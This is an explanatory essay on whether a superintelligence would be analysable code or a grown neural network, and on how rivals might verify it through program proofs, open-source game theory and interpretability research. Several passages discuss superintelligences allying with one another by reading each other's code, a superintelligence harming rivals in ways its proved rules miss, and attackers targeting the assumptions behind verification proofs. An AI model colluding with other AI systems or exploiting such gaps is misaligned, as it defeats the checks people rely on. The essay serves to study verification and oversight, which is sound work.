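# Analysable programs or grown neural networks: which architecture superintelligence would have, and whether rivals could inspect it

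## Two ways to build a mind, and why a rival would care

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used the word in much this sense and allowed that the machine could be a digital computer, a set of networked computers or even cultured brain tissue. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, use a stricter definition, requiring a system more capable than large organisations of people. They also leave the design open, since one of their four routes to superintelligence involves a change in the basic approach to AI.

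Researchers have long had two main ideas of what such a machine might be. One is a symbolic program, which is software built from explicit rules and named data structures. An example is Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense. Bostrom wrote in 1998 that a team had been typing facts and rules of thumb into it for over a decade. The other idea is a neural network, a system of many simple connected units. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly the units affect one another and so shape how the network behaves. Most leading general-purpose AI models are now transformers, a type of neural network, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

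### Telling even numbers from odd

A very small task shows the difference. Here is a symbolic program, in the language Python, that tells whether a whole number is even:

```
def is_even(n):
    remainder = n % 2
    return remainder == 0
```

The first line names the task and its input. The second divides the input by 2 and keeps the remainder, and the third returns "true" if the remainder is 0. Anyone who knows what the symbols mean can see that the answer is right for every whole number, including numbers nobody will ever try.

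A neural network for the same job can be a single unit. Its input is a number from 0 to 15 written as four binary digits, which count eights, fours, twos and ones, so 6 becomes 0110. The unit multiplies each digit by a weight, then adds the results and one more number, called the bias. It outputs "even" if the total is above zero and "odd" otherwise.

A training procedure sets this unit's weights and bias, without anyone writing in a rule for evenness. All five values start at zero, and the procedure corrects them after each mistake. If the unit wrongly answers "odd", the procedure adds each digit to its weight and adds 1 to the bias. If the unit wrongly answers "even", it subtracts the same amounts. Counting up from 0, the unit gets 0 to 4 wrong and every later number right. Its weights are then 0, 1, 0 and −2, and its bias is 1. The total for 6 is 2, so the unit answers "even", and the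 total for 7 is 0, so it answers "odd".

Running the same training downward from 15, and repeating it until there are no more mistakes, gives weights of 1, 1, 1 and −4, again with a bias of 1. Both versions sort all sixteen numbers correctly. In the first version, the weight of 1 on the fours digit is left over from the correction after the number 4 and has nothing to do with evenness.

With only five numbers, a patient reader can still work out why the unit succeeds: the negative weight on the ones digit always cancels out everything else. This is hard to do for large networks because they have so many numbers. The image classifier in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), which sorts tiny pictures into six classes, has 124,098 trained parameters, most of them weights. Large language models, the networks behind AI chatbots, have billions, according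 to MIT News' *Teaching large language models to absorb new knowledge*.

### Where the knowledge sits

Both designs compute, since an ordinary program runs the neural network too, though people sometimes call one "computational" and the other "connectionist" (the older word for work on neural networks). The program for the evenness unit would need only to multiply, add and compare, and the program for a language model need not be much longer. In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published *microgpt*, 200 lines of plain Python that train and run a small GPT-type model. Karpathy wrote that everything larger systems add is "just efficiency".

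Someone who read all 200 lines would know how the model learns and how it produces text, but almost nothing about what a particular trained model will write, because that depends on the weights, which are not in the file. A symbolic program stores its knowledge in text with named parts, while a network stores it in a long list of numbers, and the readable code around those numbers is much the same whatever the network has learned.

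The line between the two has become less sharp. In "weight-space programming", a term MIT researchers introduced in November 2026, a language model writes another network's weights directly from a plain-language description. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) describes two early results. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra repaired a failing controller for a simulated car in one reply, changing 3.5% of its weights. It also wrote the weights of blank networks, which then played games better than networks with 100 million steps of conventional training. *Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for turning plain-language descriptions into small neural programs for jobs where clean rules are hard to write, such as picking out the important lines in a computer's log.

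So a neural network need not be a grown system, meaning one produced by training or evolutionary search rather than designed by hand. An outsider cares more about whether the system is analysable, meaning that someone can derive general claims about its behaviour from its description with a feasible amount of work. The three lines of Python are easily analysable, and type checking and machine-checked proof usually work on text of that sort. The evenness unit is analysable too, because it is tiny.

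### An old argument

The dispute between the two camps is older than today's networks. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, tried to settle it in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990). He described symbolic work as top-down. The researcher starts with a whole task, such as playing a game, and breaks it into parts simple enough to program. Connectionist work is bottom-up. It starts with simple units and looks for ways to connect them that produce something larger.

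Minsky thought both approaches were stuck. Symbolic programs could reason and plan, but everyday life is full of exceptions. Programmers added a rule for each one, and as the rules multiplied, new ones interfered with old ones more often. Networks could recognise patterns, but they were poor at parsing sentences and at reasoning towards a goal. Minsky wrote that asking which approach was best was "simply a wrong question", and proposed building systems that combined both.

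Minsky thought the worst weakness of networks was what the essay calls the Problem of Opacity, that nothing outside a network can get at the knowledge in its numbers. He suspected that even the parts of a human brain face this problem with one another. They get round it mostly by watching what the other parts do and forming a rough model of them, "as though they were like miniature scientists". Minsky thought symbolic programs could become opaque too. A programmer can rewrite a logical formula in a uniform standard form that is easier to process, but this can break up the structure that made it intelligible.

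Minsky also expected uniform networks to stall beyond a certain size, though he allowed that the size might be very large. The evidence so far is against him. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits transformers with big gains in language processing and says that AI systems reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2025. The complaint about opacity does not depend on that forecast, because better reasoning does not necessarily make a network easier to read.

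In September 1998 the argument resumed on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in radical future technology. Emmanuel Charpentier (1998) began by saying that the animal brain is the only design known to produce intelligence, and that it is a network of associations. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1998), who was working on an AI design that used neither neural nets nor rule-based systems, replied that flatworms have neural nets too, so human brains must use "more powerful principles".

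Yudkowsky added the next day that a home computer can simulate a neural network, and that a brain is no more "built on" neurons than a spreadsheet is built on silicon atoms. He argued that somebody would have to program in memory and abstract thought, because they would not emerge by themselves. Charpentier asked how anyone would program analogy, and predicted that analogy, imagination and intuition would emerge from artificial networks that copied natural ones. Yudkowsky replied in *Classical AI vs. connectionism* that both schools were "flat wrong". He said that analogy could be broken into simpler elements, as the program Copycat had shown, and that thought had to be programmed by hand.

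Charpentier's guess about how capable AI would arrive has held up better. Today's systems translate, write and draw analogies, and nobody programmed those skills by hand. But the spreadsheet comparison is still good. A person could know everything about silicon and nothing about the spreadsheet, and a full account of a network's units may likewise leave out the procedure they jointly carry out. Interpretability research, which tries to explain trained networks by studying their internal parts, is largely an attempt to find that procedure.

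The two sides also disagreed implicitly about what an outsider would find on inspecting the machine. A mind that programmers had built by hand would have code with separate parts for memory, goals and analogy, which a mind whose abilities had emerged would lack.

### Reading a rival's source code

That difference matters once there is more than one superintelligence. People often suggest that superintelligences could trust each other in a way that humans cannot, by reading each other's source code. *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* lists code inspection among the usual reasons for expecting AIs to ally, but argues that they would do so even without it.

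The idea has a mathematical form called open-source game theory. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side gains by betraying the other, although both would be better off cooperating. Each program receives the other's exact code. One type cooperates if it finds a proof, up to a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and betrays the opponent otherwise. When the length limit is large enough, two copies of this program cooperate, and neither player would gain by switching to another program (a program equilibrium).

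On the forum LessWrong, Joey Marcellino asked whether any of this would apply to real machines. Marcellino pointed out that the "source code" of a superintelligence is "likely to be a neural network rather than something amenable to formal methods". If so, it is unclear whether any computer could do the necessary reasoning in a reasonable time.

The objection is about how much computation is needed, and it is a good one. The mathematics doesn't rule out networks, and Duclaux and colleagues list model weights among the things that can serve as a program. But a program that searches only for proofs up to a certain length will defect against a perfectly cooperative network if the shortest proof of the network's cooperation is longer than that.

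The one person who replied to Marcellino thought it unclear whether superintelligences would still be neural networks "deep into the intelligence explosion", the period in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, and guessed, without giving a reason, that they would not. The reply does separate what the first superintelligence will be made of from what its successors will be made of, a distinction missing from the objection. If a network came first and then designed a readable replacement for itself, Marcellino's problem would be temporary.

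Paulson raised the same doubt in *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*. To Paulson, saying that AIs could read each other's source code sounds like saying that humans could coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans. The idea would be feasible only with much better interpretability.

The comparison with a brain scan is fair about understanding but too pessimistic about access. Each point in a brain scan averages over many thousands of cells, whereas a file of weights is complete and exact. Whoever holds the file can copy it and run the copy on any input, which nobody can do with a scan of a person. Paulson considered such testing, but answered that it is hard to build a test setting that a clever system will mistake for the real world. One reply to Paulson held that sufficiently intelligent AIs would want the benefits of cooperation and would be clever enough to solve interpretability.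 That may be true, but it assumes the ability in question, and a cleverer AI may well have to interpret a larger and stranger network.

### What inspection requires

To inspect a system, or "read its source code", a rival must obtain the system's description, know that this description is what actually runs, and be able to analyse it. The rival could be another AI, a company or a state.

For a symbolic program, the description is its text and stored data. For a network, it is the weights, the code that runs them, and anything else the developer has attached, such as output filters or software that lets the model use tools. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but outsiders can only send questions to a closed one. Duclaux and colleagues call full transparency a strong assumption because in most practical settings the players have only partial access to one another.

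A description of a rival's system is of little use if the rival can hand over one system and run another. Theoretical models rule this out by defining the program that the opponent reads as the program that acts, and experiments use a referee to ensure the same thing. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models write short Python programs, exchange them and let those programs play. Each side can rely on the code it has read, but that code reveals nothing about the weights of the model that wrote it or what the model would write next time. Real rivals may have no referee to ensure that the program they read is the one that runs.

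The choice between a symbolic program and a network matters most for how well a rival can analyse the system. Weights are as easy to copy as program text, and a cheat can swap either for a different file. But a rival who can read a program may still be unable to analyse it. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. Analysing an arbitrary program proved so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. The organisers of a follow-up tournament gave entrants a safe way to run the opponent's program and see what it did, which does not require readable code.

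## What makes a program analysable

Having a program's text, as the tournament entrants did, does not guarantee that the program is readable, predictable or provable, and people often confuse the three. A program is readable if a person can follow its text. It is predictable if someone can foresee its output without running it. It is provable, with respect to a stated property, if someone can derive that property from the text.

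A classical chess engine, meaning one with no neural network, lists the legal moves, tries each one on an internal board, lists the opponent's replies, and continues this way to a fixed depth. It scores the final positions with a formula that a person wrote, which might give nine points for a queen and five for a rook. Then it works backwards, assuming that each side picks the move that is best for itself, and plays the move with the best result.

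A student could understand all of this in an afternoon and still be unable to predict the engine's next move. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so the next six moves could go about 700 million ways. The practical way to learn the engine's move is to run it. An author who could foresee every move could play as well as the engine does.

Yet some claims about the engine are easy to prove. It picks only from its list of legal moves, so a reader can prove that it never makes an illegal move by checking just the part that makes the list. It always moves eventually, because the search has a fixed depth and every position has a finite number of moves. Proving that it never loses would be much harder, and would come close to solving chess.

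Being able to read a program is also different from being able to predict what it will do. Most people can predict what a pocket calculator will show for 2 + 2 without being able to read its circuits. Conversely, a program of a few lines can search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. The program is easy to read, but proving that it never stops would mean proving Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unproven since 1742.

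A superintelligence written in readable code would still be unpredictable, as a chess engine is, because anyone who could foresee all its decisions would be about as capable as it is. A rival deciding whether to trust it needs a proof that it will stay within certain bounds whatever it decides, rather than a prediction of its decisions.

### Checking a payment program

The cheapest proofs of this kind come from type checking, an automatic check that every part of a program handles only the kinds of data it was declared to handle. Suppose that a company wants no single payment to exceed 500 euros, which is 50,000 cents:

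```
from typing import NewType

Euros = NewType("Euros", int)
Cents = NewType("Cents", int)

def within_limit(amount: Cents) -> bool:
    return amount <= 50000

def pay(amount: Euros) -> None:
    if within_limit(amount):
        send(amount)
```

The lines with `NewType` declare two kinds of whole number. The function `within_limit` takes an amount in cents and returns true or false. The function `pay` takes an amount in euros and, if it is within the limit, passes it to `send`, which is defined elsewhere and transfers that many euros.

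The program has a serious bug. If someone asks for 600 euros, `pay` passes 600 to `within_limit`, which treats it as 600 cents and returns true. The program then pays out the 600 euros, as it would any sum up to 50,000 euros.

Python ignores the labels when it runs the program, but a separate type checker reads them beforehand. It records that `within_limit` takes cents and that `amount`, in `pay`, is in euros. At the call `within_limit(amount)`, it finds euros where there should be cents and reports an error. The programmer can repair the line by writing `within_limit(to_cents(amount))`, where `to_cents` takes euros and returns cents. The checker then checks the new line, starting with the inner call, and finds that every type matches.

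The checker never ran the program or used data from an actual payment, so its result holds for every amount. But it established only that the types match. If the programmer had typed 500000 instead of 50000, the types would still match and the limit would be ten times too high.

Richer types can catch that mistake as well. In some languages a programmer can define a type that contains only amounts of up to 500 euros, and declare that `send` accepts nothing else. The checker then rejects the program unless it can prove that every amount passed to `send` is within the limit. Sometimes it can do this from the code alone, but otherwise the programmer has to supply the proof.

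The argument for the repaired program is short. `send` runs only if `within_limit` returned true, which happens only if the number of cents is at most 50,000. `to_cents` multiplies by 100, and nothing changes `amount` between the check and `send`, so the number of euros sent is at most 500. In formal verification, a person or a machine writes such an argument in a formal language, citing a rule for each step, and a small program called a proof checker confirms that every step follows. This check is routine, although finding the proof can be extremely hard. The requirement being proved is called the specification.

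### Making the owner supply the proof

That difference in difficulty is useful when two parties do not trust each other. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) uses it in a method called proof-carrying code. In the paper, an operating system's kernel, the part with full control of the machine, has to decide whether to run a program from an untrusted source.

The recipient first publishes a safety policy. The program's owner writes a proof that the program obeys this policy and sends the program and proof together. The recipient's software then goes through the program from the last instruction to the first, collecting a condition for every use of memory, such as "this address must be one the program may write to". It combines these conditions into a single logical formula, and the recipient accepts the program only if the proof establishes that formula.

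The recipient works out the formula from the code it received, so the owner cannot substitute a proof about a different, better-behaved program. Tampering in transit goes unnoticed only if the altered code still obeys the policy. The recipient does not need to know the owner or consult an outside authority.

Necula and Lee tried this on packet filters, small programs that select which network messages to let through. Each proof was checked once, in 1 to 3 milliseconds. The filters then ran with no further safety checks, which made them faster than filters made safe in other ways. Software found the proofs automatically, but these filters had no loops, which made the proofs much easier. Necula and Lee considered automatic proof-finding one of the most serious obstacles to wider use.

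*Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*, an essay by a former student of Necula's, proposes the same arrangement for AI agents that want to trade skills but have good reason to distrust each other. Whoever writes a piece of code usually understands it best, so it makes sense for them to write the proof too. According to the essay, most early work on the method dealt with memory safety, meaning that a program touches only the memory it has been given. Proving this falls far short of proving that an agent keeps its agreements.

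### How much a proof costs

The best-known large proof concerns seL4, a microkernel, or kernel cut down to the essentials. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that the kernel's code does only what its specification allows. The specification is about a third as long as the code, which has 8,700 lines in the programming language C and 600 in assembly language. The proof ran to 200,000 lines. Writing the C took about two person-months, after two person-years on a prototype. The proof took about 20 person-years, 11 of them on seL4 itself and the rest on reusable tools and methods.

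The team described the kernel at three levels of detail, from the specification down to the C code. They proved that every step the C program could take matches a step in the description above it. Most of the work went into more than 150 invariants, statements that stay true however the kernel runs. One invariant is that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the expected type. This resembles type checking, but the invariants are stricter than ordinary types and can depend on the situation or rule out particular values.

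Klein and colleagues also designed the kernel so that they could prove things about it. For example, it mostly ignores interruptions while it is working, because proofs about code that can switch tasks at any moment are much harder. Testing and everyday use revealed 16 defects in the C code before the main proof work on it began, and the proof work revealed another 144.

All this rests on assumptions. In 2009 the team assumed that the hardware, the assembler code, the start-up code and the compiler (the program that translates C into machine instructions) were correct. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* gives the current list. For some types of processor, it no longer includes the compiler, because automatic tools now verify the compiler's output. The list still includes about 340 lines of assembler on Arm processors, some 1,200 lines of start-up code and the hardware, and the proofs also assume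 that devices able to write directly to memory will not overwrite the kernel.

Since then the proofs have become much larger. *The seL4 Verification Journey* (Andronick, 2022) reports that seL4's had passed a million lines. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, commercially uses a verified system called the Nitro Isolation Engine to keep customers' virtual machines apart when they share a computer. Chong, Dockins and colleagues report about 330,000 lines of models and proofs for it. The team planned to verify it from the beginning. So far the proofs cover the core operations on virtual machines but not, for example, the management of attached devices.

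Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, worked on proofs for xv6, a 6,657-line kernel that runs on several processor cores at once and was not written with proof in mind. With AI agents helping to write the proofs, the work took 102 days and produced 1.6 million lines of proof, or about 240 for each line of code, compared with 23 for seL4 in 2009. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it.

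Google DeepMind's verification of the encryption code behind the messaging app Signal, published in November 2026, is the largest of these projects by lines of proof. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports 1.2 million lines on the mathematics of the protocol and 5.3 million on the compiled code. The work took four weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). So the labour has fallen a great deal, but mostly for programs of modest size, such as the xv6 kernel, which is smaller than seL4 was in 2009.

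### What Rice's theorem rules out

A rival cannot build one analyser that correctly answers a given question about the behaviour of every program. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953, proves this for any property that some programs have and others lack, provided the property concerns what programs do rather than how their text looks.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's work on the halting problem. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program P and input x, whether P will ever stop when it runs on x. If such a decider existed, someone could write a program that it gets wrong. That program would run the decider on its own code and then do the opposite, running for ever if the answer is "it stops" and stopping if the answer is "it runs for ever".

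Suppose an analyser could always tell whether a program will ever betray its partner. For any program P and input x, we can write a program Q that first runs P on x in isolation, where P can't affect anything outside, and then betrays its partner. Q betrays its partner if and only if P stops on x, so the analyser could be used to determine whether P stops on x. No program can determine that in every case, so no such analyser can exist.

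The same argument works for other properties. Suppose a program that runs forever and does nothing lacks some property S, while another program R has it. We can then build a program Q that runs P on x and then behaves exactly like R. Q has S if P stops and lacks it if P doesn't, so a decider for S would also solve the halting problem. If the program that does nothing has S, the same argument applies to "not S" instead.

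Strictly, these results are about computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so an analyser could in principle check them all, but there are far too many for this to be practical.

The theorem is about analysing every program, including ones built to defeat the analyser, so it is still possible to prove things about a particular program. Klein and colleagues proved that every call to the seL4 kernel finishes, even though no method can decide whether a program finishes for all programs. Type checkers avoid the problem by being stricter than they need to be. They check how the program's text fits together without working out everything the program will do, so they reject the payment program even if the faulty line never runs.

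A recipient of proof-carrying code can be strict in the same way and refuse any program that arrives without a valid proof. This will exclude some harmless programs. If every program that never betrays had a proof of it, an analyser could settle every case by running the program while searching for a proof, since eventually either the program would betray or the search would succeed. Rice's theorem rules out such an analyser, so under any fixed set of sound proof rules, some programs that never betray have no proof of it. The owner therefore has to write a program that both does the job and has a proof. The xv6 result suggests that ordinary, carefully written code can meet this requirement even when its programmers did not plan for it.

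### Where explicit code can still mislead

One reason to doubt that a superintelligence made of explicit code would be transparent is that its specification may leave out what matters. The repaired payment program provably never sends more than 500 euros at a time, but nothing stops it from sending 500 euros a thousand times in a row. Klein and colleagues concede that their proof does not show that the specification describes what users expect. The xv6 theorem limits what the system may print but does not require it to print anything, and it does not cover data leaks between running programs. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, a New York Times article on AI systems that verify software, adds that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using a program.

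The usual reply is that a specification is shorter and simpler than the code, so its mistakes are easier to find. People can also test it or prove further things about it. The DeepMind researchers tested their method by putting two old bugs back into a copy of Signal's code, and the system proved each faulty version insecure. In proof-carrying code, the recipient writes the policy, so a rival receiving the code can at least choose which properties to require.

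Proof works well for a spending limit or a rule about who may read which file. It works much less well for "deals fairly with others", which nobody knows how to state precisely enough to prove. A superintelligence could satisfy a long list of proved rules and still harm a rival in a way the list did not cover.

A proof can also mislead because it is always about a mathematical model of a machine, which the real machine may not match, as Murray and van Oorschot (2018) point out in *BP*. Models usually assume that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it, but in a Rowhammer attack, an attacker changes a cell by rapidly accessing its neighbours. The Spectre attack exploits the way processors predict the outcome of a test such as "is this within the limit?" and run ahead before the test is finished, which leaves traces even when the prediction is wrong. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found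 an error in the standard processor model they had started from.

Murray and van Oorschot also reply that a proof narrows the places where something can still be wrong. seL4's record supports this. The seL4 project reports no case since 2009 in which the verified code failed to match its specification. Over the same period, it found small defects in every class of code and hardware behaviour that the proofs assumed to be correct.

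Researchers can also improve the models. *What the Proofs Assume* acknowledges that seL4's hardware model omits some channels through which secrets could leak, although the proofs assume it includes them all. One is timing, where a program learns something from how long another one takes. Sison (2026) describes work to bring timing into the proofs, provided that the hardware offers the right features. But the seL4 project accepts that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain. A superintelligent attacker would know to target these assumptions, and the good record so far dates from before such attackers existed.

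The remaining doubt is that a very large program may be too much for any reader to understand, even if each line is clear, and the proofs are larger still. But nobody has to read the proofs, which Kaashoek and Zeldovich left to the proof checker. People do have to understand what the theorem states and what it assumes, which can be hard. Murray and van Oorschot mention that Benjamin Pierce, a leading expert, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to teach it. For Signal, according to Libnanews' *Signal*, people must take about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description on trust.

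Engineers can also keep the part that needs proofs small. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* explains that the rest of Amazon's system can reach customers' data only through this engine. The proofs about isolation can therefore concentrate on that component. A symbolic superintelligence could have a similar component to control its payments or its access to weapons, and the proof about that component would hold however large and obscure the rest of the program became.

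Honesty is harder for a gatekeeper to enforce than a limit on payments, because checking whether a statement is misleading would require access to much of the information and many of the goals in the rest of the system. Even for the seL4 kernel, Klein and colleagues spent most of their effort on invariants specific to how the kernel works, some of which relate objects in distant parts of memory. A superintelligence built like Cyc might have many millions of rules, and its honesty would depend on how they worked together. None of these projects has proved a property of that kind.

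## What makes a grown network hard to analyse

The team that proved seL4 correct had also designed it, so they knew how each part worked before they began the proof. Nobody has that advantage with a trained network, because nobody designed the method it uses. Its developers choose how the units connect, which examples to train on, and a score called the loss, which measures how wrong the answers are. Training then finds the weights by search, starting from random values. It runs the network on some examples, calculates for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This cycle repeats thousands or millions of times.

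Any weights with a low loss satisfy the training objective, whether or not a person could recognise the method behind them. Emmanuel Ameisen, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, described language models as "almost grown" in O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World*. Ameisen explained that developers show the model tasks and have it improve, so it is unclear to them how the finished model works. Ameisen's team therefore studies a model as a biologist might study a mouse, switching off a part to see what stops working.

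Someone who has all the weights can compute the network's answer to any input, but only one input at a time. Justifying a claim about untried inputs usually requires some knowledge of how the network computes its answers.

Perhaps a capable enough AI could work out a network's method directly from its weights. Language models can already do a little of this. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) describes experiments at MIT in which GPT-6 Astra looked at the raw weights of four small game-playing networks and named the right game each time. When the researchers asked which of two small language models was sycophantic, or prone to flattering its user, Astra failed in all four attempts from the weights alone. It succeeded on all three pairs it tried with a tool for inspecting the models' attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words influence the next one. *Weight-space programming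 for tractor guidance controller* reports Liu and Yang's finding that Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably and networks of 3,457 weights less well. In the experiments in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, the model relied on local arithmetic and prior expectations, and did not trace the computation through the network.

### Addition on a dial

Researchers have worked out the whole method of some small networks. The best-known case is in Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The task is to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, which is how addition would work on a clock with 113 hours. A programmer needs one line:

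```
return (a + b) % 113
```

Nanda and colleagues trained the network, a small transformer with about 225,000 weights, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered every training pair correctly but still failed on most of the others, so it had only memorised its examples. After around 10,000 passes through the training pairs, it began to get nearly all the unseen pairs right. This late improvement, known as grokking, happened only when training also pushed the weights to stay small. Since the network got the training pairs right before and after the change, nobody could tell from its score on them which method it was using.

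The method that Nanda and colleagues found works like a hand on a dial with 113 positions. The hand starts at the top and moves 14 positions for each unit of the first number, then 14 for each unit of the second. For each possible answer, the hand then moves back 14 positions for each unit of that answer. If the answer is right, the hand ends at the top.

The score of a possible answer c is cos(2π × 14 × (a + b − c) / 113), which equals 1 when c is correct. The network first turns each input into a sine and a cosine, then combines them using standard trigonometric identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

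For 100 + 20, the right answer is 7. Testing 7 leaves the hand at the top after exactly 14 full turns, which scores 1. Testing 15 moves the hand back a further 112 positions, one short of a full turn, so 15 scores 0.998, almost the same as 7. The network adds up the scores from five hands, which move 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 positions per unit. On the hand that moves 35 positions, 15 scores about −0.99. If all five hands counted equally, 7 would score 5 in total and 15 about 1.4.

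Nanda and colleagues tested this account by interfering with the network. Removing the five key frequencies (the hands) reduced its performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. When they replaced the network's output with a sum of the five cosines, the sum accounted for 95% of the variation in the original scores and gave slightly better answers. Few explanations of trained networks have such strong support, but this one is still approximate.

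Networks trained separately on the same task may learn different methods. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for what these methods have in common, and reviews earlier work in which networks learned different circuits for modular addition when the training settings changed. So an analyst who understands one network can't assume that the next one works the same way.

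Networks trained to multiply on the same kind of dial also work by addition, according to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), but the mathematical tool used to analyse them obscured this. The approach had seemed to fail because researchers found the networks using all the frequencies at once, which suggested a messier method. When the divisor is a prime number, every remainder except 0 is a power of some fixed number. With a divisor of 5, for instance, the first four powers of 2 leave remainders of 2, 4, 3 and 1. To multiply 3 by 4, one can add their exponents, 3 and 2, and look up the fifth power of 2, which is 32 and leaves a remainder of 2, just as 12 does. When the numbers are arranged by exponent instead of size, only a few clean frequencies appear, and they show that the network is adding exponents on a dial.

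### Why one neuron seems to have several meanings

Since October 2026, interpretability researchers have been arguing over whether large networks also look more tangled than they are. The argument is about neurons, the single units inside a network. In 2020 researchers described a neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Many other neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity.

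The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a combination of neurons, so unrelated concepts can share neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example in which two neurons hold five concepts. Activity of 0.5 in the first neuron and 0 in the second means "dog", 1 and 0.5 means "apple", and other combinations stand for the rest. But if "dog" and "heart" are both active, their sum may look like "apple". The scheme works well only if concepts that share neurons rarely occur together.

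If superposition is typical, looking at one neuron reveals little. Researchers therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to translate the first one's activity into a longer list of cleaner units called features. The early results were exciting, but Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how confidence faded in 2024 and 2025. Different teams found different features in the same model, and a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection to God.

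Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers who described the cat-and-car neuron, took back much of this account in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape shared by a cat's pointed face and the front of a car. Pool-table corners and the pointed fronts of bullet trains also activate it, and round shapes suppress it, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*.

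In Cammarata's own explanation, which he calls recursive generalization, a neuron starts with one function during training and gains others, each related to one it already has. One neuron in a language model first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think the combination arbitrary.

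If a network has too few neurons, superposition predicts that it will pack unrelated concepts together, while recursive generalization predicts that its concepts will become broader. Cammarata trained versions of an improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the smaller ones had broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. He had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original network. Changing the architecture, while keeping the size and training data the same, raised the share to between 99% and 100%.

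That is good evidence about one family of image networks. For language models, some support comes from outside Goodfire. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as a sparse autoencoder's features do, so the autoencoder may be unnecessary. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron fires both for a question about the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper, and in both cases it adds "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

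### How many neurons can people read?

Cammarata's most quoted figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. The figures are percentages of neuron poles, the positive and negative ends of a neuron's activity. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, and about 7% have two related functions. He does not yet understand 2% to 4%.

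The usual comparison is with a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, which in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The blogger thezvi warns that the rise from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. The 2023 project studied GPT-2 XL, a much older model. It also counted whole neurons, whereas counting each end separately can turn a neuron with two unrelated functions into two clean poles. The AI that wrote the explanations was different too. In 2023 it was GPT-4, as Willison noted at the time in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*.

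A newer figure removes the first of these differences. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. If the judgements are right, a sample of 500 puts the true share within about four percentage points of that. But the 2023 project used a harder test than agreeing that a neuron has one main meaning. It scored an explanation by how well a model could use it to predict the neuron's activity. So the improvement is probably real, but nobody can tell its size from these two percentages.

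Cammarata accepts that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how much weak activity is included. One neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to related things such as MAGA hats, so its number of jobs depends on whether the auditor counts the weaker responses as separate jobs. He included a single score mainly because early reviewers felt lost without one.

Prediction is a better test, because a vague description will fail it. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied this test to another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. In a comparison with random text, a second model given only the description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. This comparison is fairly easy, because random text seldom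 has anything to do with the neuron's subject.

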